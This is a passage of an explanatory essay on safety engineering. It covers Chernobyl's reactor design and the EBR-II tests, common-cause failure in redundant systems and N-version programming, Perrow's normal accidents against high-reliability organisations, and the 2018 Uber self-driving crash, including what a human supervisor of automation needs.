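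Other charges still stood, including that the crew had run the reactor with too few rods in the core and changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. INSAG still called their critical actions "most ill judged". But the operators understood the margin of rods as a way of keeping power even across a very large core, and nobody had told them that the emergency system depended on it. The instrument that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

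The commission's stronger argument for blaming the design was that the crew could have reached a similar state without breaking any rule. Suppose a grid fault had made the reactor automatically cut its power from full to 200–300 MW, starting with a permitted margin of 26 rods. About an hour later, xenon could have reduced the margin below 15 rods, and any attempt to shut down could then have had the same result.

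Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, thought INSAG-7 still did not go far enough. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected its suggestion that the high flow of water had caused boiling at the bottom of the core and made the reactor unstable. He had a personal stake, because a Soviet court had imprisoned him for the accident, but INSAG described its own findings as open to revision.

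The people with the authority to fix the positive scram knew about it for more than two years before the accident and did not fix it. Physicists had measured it in late 1983, during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's Unit 4 itself. The chief designer recommended that operators never fully raise more than 150 of the 211 rods, but the recommendation did not reach the operating instructions. He also promised changes to the rods and did not make them. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. INSAG concluded that safety culture, the priority that an organisation and its managers give to safety, was poor throughout the Soviet nuclear industry as well as in the control room.

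### EBR-II

EBR-II belonged to Argonne National Laboratory and produced about 62 MW of heat, compared with 3,200 MW for an RBMK. It used metal fuel, and its core sat in a large pool of liquid sodium that cooled it.

The laboratory approached the full-power tests in stages. In June 1984 the engineers stopped the pumps and inserted the control rods at the same time, to check that sodium would circulate by natural convection, with hot sodium rising and cooler sodium sinking. In May 1985 they stopped the pumps without inserting the rods, but started from reduced power. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* explains that the reduced power kept temperatures well below the point at which metal fuel and its steel cladding begin to melt together. The results agreed well with computer predictions.

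On 3 April 1986, engineers at EBR-II ran two tests from full power (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1988). In the first, they cut power to both main pumps and to the pump in the intermediate loop, which carries heat towards the steam generators. Core temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds, then fell far below that peak as fission power declined towards zero. In the second test, the engineers kept the main pumps running but stopped the intermediate loop, where flow almost ceased within about three minutes. With nowhere to send its heat, the reactor shut itself down again.

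Sumner and Wei (2012), in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*, call the peak temperature in the first test high but acceptable. *Results and implications of the EBR-II inherent safety demonstration tests* attributes both shutdowns mainly to thermal expansion and reports no damage to the core or plant.

When the pumps stopped, the sodium in the core became hotter, and so did the metal around it. The core expanded slightly, more neutrons escaped through the gaps, and the reaction weakened. As power fell, however, the fuel itself cooled, which pushed reactivity back up. The reactor settled where the two effects balanced. For slow changes, reactor engineers write the balance as

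$$A(P-1) + B\left(\frac{P}{F}-1\right) + C\,\Delta T = 0$$

Here $P$ is the power and $F$ is the coolant flow, both as fractions of their normal values, and $\Delta T$ is the change in the temperature of the sodium entering the core. The coefficients $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all negative. $A$ reflects how much hotter the fuel is than the coolant, $B$ reflects how much the coolant heats up as it passes through the core, and $C$ captures the effect of warmer sodium entering the core.

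After a loss of flow, the incoming sodium is at first about as warm as before, so $\Delta T$ is close to zero. As $P$ becomes very small, the equation gives $P/F = 1 + A/B$, where $P/F$ is the sodium's temperature rise through the core relative to normal. If the normal rise is 100°C, the new rise settles at 150°C when $A$ is half of $B$, and at 400°C when $A$ is three times $B$. These values are only illustrations, and the rise can briefly peak higher before it settles. Metal conducts heat well, so EBR-II's metal fuel ran only a little hotter than its coolant and $A$ was small. The ceramic fuel in most reactors runs much hotter inside, so it adds more reactivity as it cools.

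After a loss of heat sink, the pumps still run, so $F$ stays at 1 and the equation gives $\Delta T = (A+B)/C$. The incoming sodium warms by that amount, and the reaction stops. The large pool slows this warming.

Idaho National Laboratory's *1986 Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* describes the first test as simulating the failures that caused the meltdowns at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. This is a poor description of Chernobyl, where a power surge destroyed the reactor while half the pumps were still running normally. The tests showed that EBR-II could survive a loss of cooling, but they did not include a sudden large addition of reactivity, and the plant was about a fiftieth of the size of an RBMK. The first test also had some powered cooling, since Sumner and Wei's data for it include the flow from a small battery-powered auxiliary pump.

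Still, the comparison supports the critics of control on an important point. EBR-II did not need a shutdown command, while the one given at Chernobyl was probably fatal, mainly because of physics that the reactors' designers had chosen years earlier. More authority would not have helped the Chernobyl operator at 01:23:40, because he already had the right to stop the reactor and used it.

### The RBMKs that kept running

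After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union modified its RBMK reactors rather than closing them all, which would have been the only remedy if their structure had made safe operation impossible. It announced the main changes in less than a month and a half. By 1990, RBMKs produced 47.8% of the country's nuclear electricity. Chernobyl's Unit 3 ran until December 2000, and several Russian RBMKs were still running in the mid-2020s.

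The second Soviet investigation in INSAG-7 and the report's own appendix list the changes:

| Feature | Unit 4 in April 1986 | RBMKs after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed absorbers in the core | 1 | 80–90 |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Operating reactivity margin | 8 rods (the rules required 15) | 43–48 rods |
| Void effect | about $+4\beta$ to $+5\beta$ | about $+1\beta$ |
| Time to insert the control rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
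| Separate fast shutdown rods | none | 24, in under 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady operation | no limit | 700 MW |

Engineers also replaced the control rods with ones that left no column of water at the bottom. Control rooms got a display of the margin, and operators now needed two keys to bypass the emergency system.

The absorbers and new rods changed the reactor's physics, while the 24 fast rods added control. The fast rods add more than $2\beta$ of negative reactivity in under 2.5 seconds, which comfortably exceeds the remaining void effect. Because that effect is still positive, the modified RBMK, unlike EBR-II, is not inherently safe. Its feedback is still dangerous, but now weak enough for a much faster control system to handle. Speeding up the rods alone would have left the old void effect in place and, without the new rod design, the positive scram as well.

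INSAG got these figures from Soviet organisations and was careful to write that it had "been told" them, but full-scale tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988 confirmed the speed of the fast rods. The operating record is more independent evidence. By a rough count from start-up and closure dates, RBMKs had run for about 80 reactor-years before Chernobyl and have run for more than 400 since without a similar accident. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 80 per reactor-year, the chance of such a record would be under 1%. But one accident is a weak basis for estimating a rate, and a risk of 1 in 130, which no regulator would accept today, would still have about a 5% chance of producing the same record. The record also cannot separate the effect of the new hardware from that of better training and less secrecy.

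### Heat after shutdown

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the products of fission are radioactive and go on decaying. By a standard approximation, a reactor that has run for a year still produces about 6% of its full power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. For a reactor the size of an RBMK, 1% is over 30 MW, enough to melt the core if nothing carries the heat away. For EBR-II, 1% was about 0.6 MW, and the core sat in a large pool of sodium.

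Reactors with stabilising physics have melted when they lost cooling after shutdown. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, the control rods stopped the chain reaction within seconds of the first fault. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

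At Fukushima in Japan, in March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later and caused a common-cause failure by flooding most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. All three cores melted over the following days. Unit 1 had a passive cooling system that condensed the reactor's steam and returned the water by gravity, but its valves needed electricity. The operators had closed some of the valves shortly before the wave to avoid cooling the reactor too quickly, and after the power failed they could not tell whether the system was working.

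Better design can also reduce a reactor's dependence on operators and outside power. The AP1000, a more recent American reactor, stores water above its containment building and can cool itself for 72 hours without either, after which someone has to refill the tank.

At EBR-II, the design determined whether the chain reaction would stop when cooling failed, and it gave the staff a long time to deal with the remaining heat. They still had to maintain the plant and keep the core close to the one used in their predictions. Otherwise the stabilising feedback might have changed without anyone noticing, as it did in the RBMKs when operators removed the absorbers. INSAG had the same worry about the repaired RBMKs. The richer fuel would keep the void effect small only if operators replaced it as early as before, because the effect would grow again if they ran each load for longer.

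## Redundant safeguards: when adding more protection helps

Spare equipment is probably the most familiar way to spend resources on safety. Fukushima's backup generators were an example, and one flood disabled most of them. How much safer spare equipment makes a system depends largely on how often a single cause can disable all of it.

### Two devices and a shared cause

Suppose a safety device fails once in every 1,000 times a plant needs it. The plant installs two, either of which is enough. If the failures are independent, meaning that one device's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, both fail once in a million times.

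Now suppose that 5% of each device's failures come from a common cause that disables every device at once, such as a flood, or a technician who makes the same mistake on each of them. If $p$ is the failure rate of one device, $c$ is the share of failures with a common cause, and $n$ is the number of devices, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

$$P_n \approx cp + \big((1-c)\,p\big)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, this gives the following number of total failures per million demands:

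| Devices | No common cause | 5% common cause | 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 51 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 50 | 10 |

Even with the common cause, the second device prevents about 95% of the failures, so it is worth having. But the pair fails about fifty times as often as it would if the devices failed independently, and a third device barely helps. The plant would do better to spend the money on separating the two devices it already has, for example by putting them in different rooms, running them from different power supplies, or buying them from different manufacturers. The X-29 had three analog backup channels behind its three digital ones partly because, as Stein explains, an undiscovered design error would affect identical channels in the same way.

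### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Physical parts often wear out at different times, so it can be reasonable to assume that hardware failures are independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this reasoning does not extend to software, which fails because of design mistakes that are repeated in every copy of a program.

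In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed a way around this called N-version programming. Several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Advocates expected the programmers to make different mistakes. Some thought each version could then be less reliable than a single program needed to be, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

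*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this expectation. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

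The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 127 joint failures, a tenth of the real number. The test statistic was 100.5, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

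Some pairs were much worse than the average. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson thought these faults arose because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because of their specification.

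This could make programs fail together even if their programmers never influence each other. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each program then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs, but two programs fail together on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence predicts. A third program would help, because all three fail together on only 1 in 100,000. Whether to add another safeguard therefore depends on the type of common cause. Another program may handle a hard input correctly, but a flood that disables the generators in a basement will also disable any generator added there.

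### The criticism and the later evidence

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that it used casual classroom programming and a small problem, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams had worked in six languages, and the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs included only one identical pair.

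Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that a voting system compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, and quite different mistakes can cause that. The UCLA study had not tested for these shared failures. Its 64-page specification also told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left less room for the versions to differ. Knight and Leveson's own programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, no worse than industrial software. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had tested 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

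The reply seems to have the better of the argument about independence, though no one in the dispute had tested large programs written by professionals. But the same data show that N-version programming works to some extent:

| Experiment | One version fails | Majority of three fail | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 0.000001 |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | at most about 0.0001 |

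The last column is a rough calculation from the individual failure rates. Groups of three failed about 18 times less often than single programs in the first experiment and 30 times less often in the second. In the first, the improvement was still far smaller than expected if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson objected to engineers relying on the method for extreme reliability, though they never claimed it was useless. They also noted that nobody had shown that three versions were a better use of money than one version with more testing.

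Different versions of a program are more useful when the system has a safe state to fall back on. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if they disagreed, the signals turned red. The Airbus A310 used two to control its flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if they disagreed, because the aircraft could land without it. Two programs were enough in both cases because nobody needed to know which one was right. The programs would be dangerous only if both made the same mistake at the same time.

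N-version programming was long too expensive for most uses. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because language models have made programs cheap to write. But these programs are not necessarily diverse, and several from one model might share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had a more basic objection to adding safeguards. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because the systems are complex and tightly coupled. Complexity here means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack for stopping the sequence. He called such accidents normal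 because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

Redundancy can make a system more complex, since every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Its designers had added the plates late in the project as a safety measure.

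Perrow also thought that authority could not solve the problem. Operators need freedom to deal with surprises in a complex system, but in a tightly coupled one they need to follow central orders exactly, because there is no time to improvise. A system with both features needs both at once, which he thought no organisation could provide. For this reason he wanted societies to give up nuclear power, but he wanted them to keep aviation and improve it.

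### Sagan's guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons that apply to redundancy in general.

The first is common-cause failure. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine stops on one flight in 1,000, and each catches fire and destroys the aircraft on one flight in 100,000. With one engine, the aircraft is lost on about 1,010 flights in a million. With two, the figure falls to 21, but it rises to 30 with three and 40 with four because each extra engine is another possible fire. These numbers are invented, but they show how adding safeguards can help at first and then do harm. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any of them might work for the attackers.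 *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

Sagan's second reason is that people do less when they think somebody else will act. Psychologists have found this repeatedly in experiments on bystanders, who may also take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

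The third is that people take more risks once they feel protected. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals. When hot gas damaged the first seal on several flights, managers were partly reassured by the second and kept launching. In January 1986, cold weather stiffened both seals in one joint, and Challenger broke apart.

Everything depends on how strong these effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed this by changing one assumption in Sagan's model of shirking. In that model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. If any one guard can stop the attack, the chance that at least one succeeds works out as follows:

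| Guards | Each loses 15 points (Sagan) | Each loses 15% (Bunn) | Each loses 5% (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version implies that six guards are useless, which is hard to believe because many sites employ far more. But Bunn had no data for the other columns either. He listed more ways a rushed expansion could backfire, such as longer shifts that tire guards and weaker background checks. He cited interviews suggesting that both were happening at American plants.

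He also described ways a larger force can improve security. Some guards said they would run from an attack because they expected to lose, and might stay if there were more of them. A larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task. A traitor who would be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers probably would not be among twenty. Guards are also not much like spare engines, because one guard alone usually cannot defeat a group of attackers. The engineer George Apostolakis made a similar objection in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), calling redundancy in Sagan's sense of little relevance to nuclear security.

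Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's three effects on a computer. When managers kept adding guards, only infiltration was enough on its own to reduce security. Shirking wasted much of the extra effort and made infiltration worse, while extra risk-taking used up the safety margin. When managers also expanded their ability to vet and supervise guards, security reached the target. Shirking alone did not reduce security partly because the model assumes guards never lose more than 45% of their effectiveness, so adding enough guards always makes up for the loss. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how the effects might combine than of how large they are.

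Bunn pointed out that Sagan had not recommended against more guards. Sagan had warned that managers should check how each addition affects the rest of the system, and that warning would apply equally to a company that adds staff to an AI safety team.

### How aircraft carriers stay safe

Around the time Perrow published his book, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. The group included the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin. They called these high-reliability organisations, and the most surprising was the American aircraft carrier.

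An aircraft carrier seems to have everything that Perrow warned about. Aircraft take off and land within seconds of each other on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and bombs. Many of the crew are about 20 years old, and almost all of them leave within 40 months. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) explains how the crews cope.

For example, a landing aircraft catches a cable that runs to a braking engine below deck, which the crew must set for the aircraft's weight. Too high a setting can tear the hook off the aircraft, and with too low a setting the aircraft may roll off the deck into the sea. There are four engines, each in its own compartment with its own team, so a mistake by one team does not affect the others. All four could be wrong together only if the order from the tower was wrong, and the tower has several independent checks.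 Up to a dozen people around the ship also listen to the settings over the radio and speak up if something sounds unusual.

By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 landings, or about a million engine settings, without a recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. Experienced crew remembered six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years. Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at about one in a million settings.

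A crowded ship has little room for spare people, so the navy trains its crew to do several jobs. Units normally work below full capacity so they can take over if another fails. Training never stops, and the researchers thought the high turnover helped because newcomers kept questioning old habits. They cited the organisational psychologist Karl Weick's warning that routine makes people complacent.

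Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck may stop flight operations without asking anyone, and has a duty to do so if something is wrong. He is not punished if he is mistaken, and his superiors often congratulate him in public if he is right. The ship still has a strict hierarchy, but officers use it less during flying, when events move too fast for orders to travel up and down the ranks.

This directly answers Perrow's dilemma about authority. Weick argued that training and a shared culture can replace many central orders, because people who have learned the same priorities will act consistently without being told. The sailor's power to stop operations on the deck is useful for the same reason. He is close enough to see the problem, he knows what normal looks like, and the rest of the crew will obey him at once.

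Air traffic control reaches a similar result in nearly the opposite way, because controllers deliberately stay away from the limit of what is possible, while aircraft carriers work close to it. Controllers train for a long time and tend to stay in the job, their equipment changes slowly, and fixed rules keep aircraft far apart, for instance by five miles. The extra distance gives a controller time to notice and correct a mistake, so it reduces the tight coupling that worried Perrow. This changes the system's structure, but it also causes delays and reduces capacity for the airlines.

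Better hardware helped make carriers safer too. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals rather than accident rates, and the navy flew far fewer aircraft by 2015. Over the same period, it introduced angled decks, which let an aircraft that misses the cables fly off again instead of hitting the aircraft parked ahead. We can't tell from these totals how much of the improvement came from training and how much from better ships and aircraft.

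### What would separate the two schools

The two schools disagree less than their names suggest. An aircraft carrier's crew makes 30,000 to 40,000 engine settings in one deployment, so an error rate of one in a million means a serious error about once in 29 deployments. Perrow could call that a normal accident, and the Berkeley group could call it excellent performance. A navy can tolerate that rate because an error usually means losing one aircraft, but the same rate might be unacceptable for a failure that destroys a city.

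Perrow and the Berkeley group differ on what good organisation can achieve. Perrow's account implies that training and spare staff will at some point stop reducing accidents in a complex, tightly coupled system, and that further safeguards may increase them, whereas on the Berkeley group's account accidents should keep falling as the organisation improves, even if the technology stays the same. To test this fairly, researchers would choose many organisations before anyone knew their safety records, measure their structure and practices separately, and then count accidents per flight or operation.

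Neither school did this. Perrow started from disasters and the Berkeley group from organisations that had few accidents, so neither could say how many others had the same features but a different record. The later book *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original researchers studied only parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. Both theories are also easy to defend after an accident. Perrow's supporters can decide that the system was more complex than it looked, and the Berkeley group's supporters can decide that the organisation was not really a high-reliability one.

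A harder problem is that accidents are rare. Suppose one type of plant has a disaster every 1,000 years and another every 2,000. If researchers watched ten plants of each type for 30 years, they would have a 64% chance of seeing no disasters. Software engineers have the same difficulty. American regulators want critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, and a single machine would take over 100,000 years to run that long. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at such low failure rates.

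Near misses are more common, but organisations record them unevenly. Carriers do not report a wrong engine setting that somebody corrects in time, even though such reports would show how often cross-checks catch errors. An organisation that encourages reporting may also look worse than one that hides its mistakes.

Bunn suggested comparing how well guard forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold, where both sides carry harmless weapons like those in laser tag. But the guards know when a test is happening, so they are least likely to shirk during one. Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded discussion at his Stanford institute, that the exchange had made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

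A change within one organisation can be more informative, because much of its structure stays the same. Rochlin and colleagues followed a carrier whose training period was cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This supports their view that training matters, but they studied only one ship and judged the danger by eye.

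## The 2018 Uber crash: a human supervisor as the last safeguard

In the autumn of 2017, Uber removed one of the two people who rode in each of its self-driving test cars. A new tablet had made it easier to log the software's mistakes, and with one person per car the company could test more cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the software failed.

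### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The car was a Volvo fitted by Uber with its own radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
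|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and labels her a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to an unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | |
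| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; a one-second delay begins | |
| about 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alarm sounds; plans to slow down gently | |
| 0.02 | | Steers left, at 39 mph |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but without that record the software treated her as standing still, or as moving along a lane as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The software was also not designed to predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators often encountered people doing so and their training covered it.

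Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and held back the brakes. The operator was supposed to take over in that second, but she got no warning until it ended. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not just to soften one.

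Uber's limits on braking were probably a worse choice than the delay. Uber had limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which deceleration could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching full permitted braking therefore took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 were left before impact. By a rough calculation, braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. With the brakes at full strength, the car needed about 68 feet to stop, and it had about 73. The Gripen crashes also involved a rate limit, but that one came from the aircraft's hydraulics, while Uber's engineers could have changed theirs in software.

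### What the operator could have done

Vasquez's phone records show that she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The lower figure assumes that she noticed Herzberg only when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. The estimate is slightly cautious because it seems to subtract the full 2.1 seconds needed to stop, although a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed. Accounting for this difference gives about 2.7 seconds from the end of the curve. Under either estimate, a driver watching the road would probably have avoided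 the crash or made it much less severe. The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

### What Uber's choices made likely

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched this off whenever the car was driving itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

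Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which its pedestrian detection was meant to work. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, repeated the scene on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

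In Volvo's simulation, a warning would also have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have been too late for Vasquez. About 19 minutes before the crash, the self-driving system had switched itself off with an alert, and it took her three seconds to take the wheel. One routine handover is weak evidence, but it suggests that she responded to alarms and that a distracted operator needed automatic braking as well as a warning.

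Uber also knew that its operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them on camera, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But its supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings unless someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

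A second person in the car could have watched the road, and would have discouraged the operator from watching television. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators per car. The NTSB thought that removing the second operator had also increased the remaining operator's workload, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

### The legal outcome and the repairs

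Local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), her office gave no further explanation.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone beside her. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone, but the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

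Vasquez broke a clear rule that she could have obeyed. But a company that employs 254 operators in one city should expect some of them to break the rule on any given night, and it can choose what happens when they do.

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The same brakes can stop a car in about 23 feet from that speed, compared with about 74 feet from 45 mph. Within nine months of the crash, Uber's engineers had also resolved the conflict that had justified switching off Volvo's emergency braking. They moved their radar to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's brake commands would take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

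Uber also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. By the same rough calculation, the faster braking alone would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, which most pedestrians survive. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only at 25 mph, and they may be harder to avoid at higher speeds.

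Uber brought back the second operator. A new camera sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop, much as a sailor on a carrier's flight deck can ask for operations to stop. Uber expected its new safety management system to take four or five years to complete, but it agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020, so we do not know how well these changes would have worked on a large fleet.

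### Why good automation makes poor supervisors

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of automated factories, explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 35 years before the crash. She noticed that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including rescuing the process when the machine fails.

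Supervising an automated system and taking over when it fails is hard. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may be clumsy when he takes over. He also needs more skill than usual at that point, because something has already gone wrong. And he needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge mentions operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to act within seconds has no time for that.

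Sustained watching is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cites experiments from the 1940s and 1950s in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Uber required its operators to take a break only after four and a half hours of driving. After the crash, it cut this to two hours. The half-hour figure may not carry over exactly, since a street offers more to look at than a display, but two hours is still a long time to stay attentive.

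Researchers call the resulting lapses automation complacency. People monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. The NTSB summarises studies in which people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed. In one experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two manual flying tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them. So complacency depends partly on where people direct their attention when they have something else to do, and Vasquez had chosen to do something else while supervising the car.

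A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Even an attentive operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and cannot verify each step in real time.

She thought operators could still be useful, and she wanted alarms, realistic simulators, and machines that fail obviously instead of masking a growing fault by correcting for it. She thought machines should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary "whatever the investment needed". If such a response was impossible to build and failure would be unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Uber did roughly the reverse, holding back the automatic response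 and relying on a person for the fastest emergencies.

Others worry that engineers who read such work will conclude that people are the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability of human performance is an indispensable asset, and that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. A person can recognise a woman pushing a bicycle even if no programmer planned for her.

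### What a supervisor needs

Any human reviewer needs time, information and the power to act. Bainbridge's work suggests that a supervisor also needs the skill to judge and correct the machine. The supervisor must also be independent of the machine's account of the situation and of managers who would prefer the supervisor not to interfere.

Vasquez met enough of the five conditions that a company using them as a checklist might have approved her car. She could take control by braking or steering. She had finished three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times. She had a clear view of the road and at least two seconds to react if she was attentive. But she got no warning, and nothing helped her stay attentive for hours.

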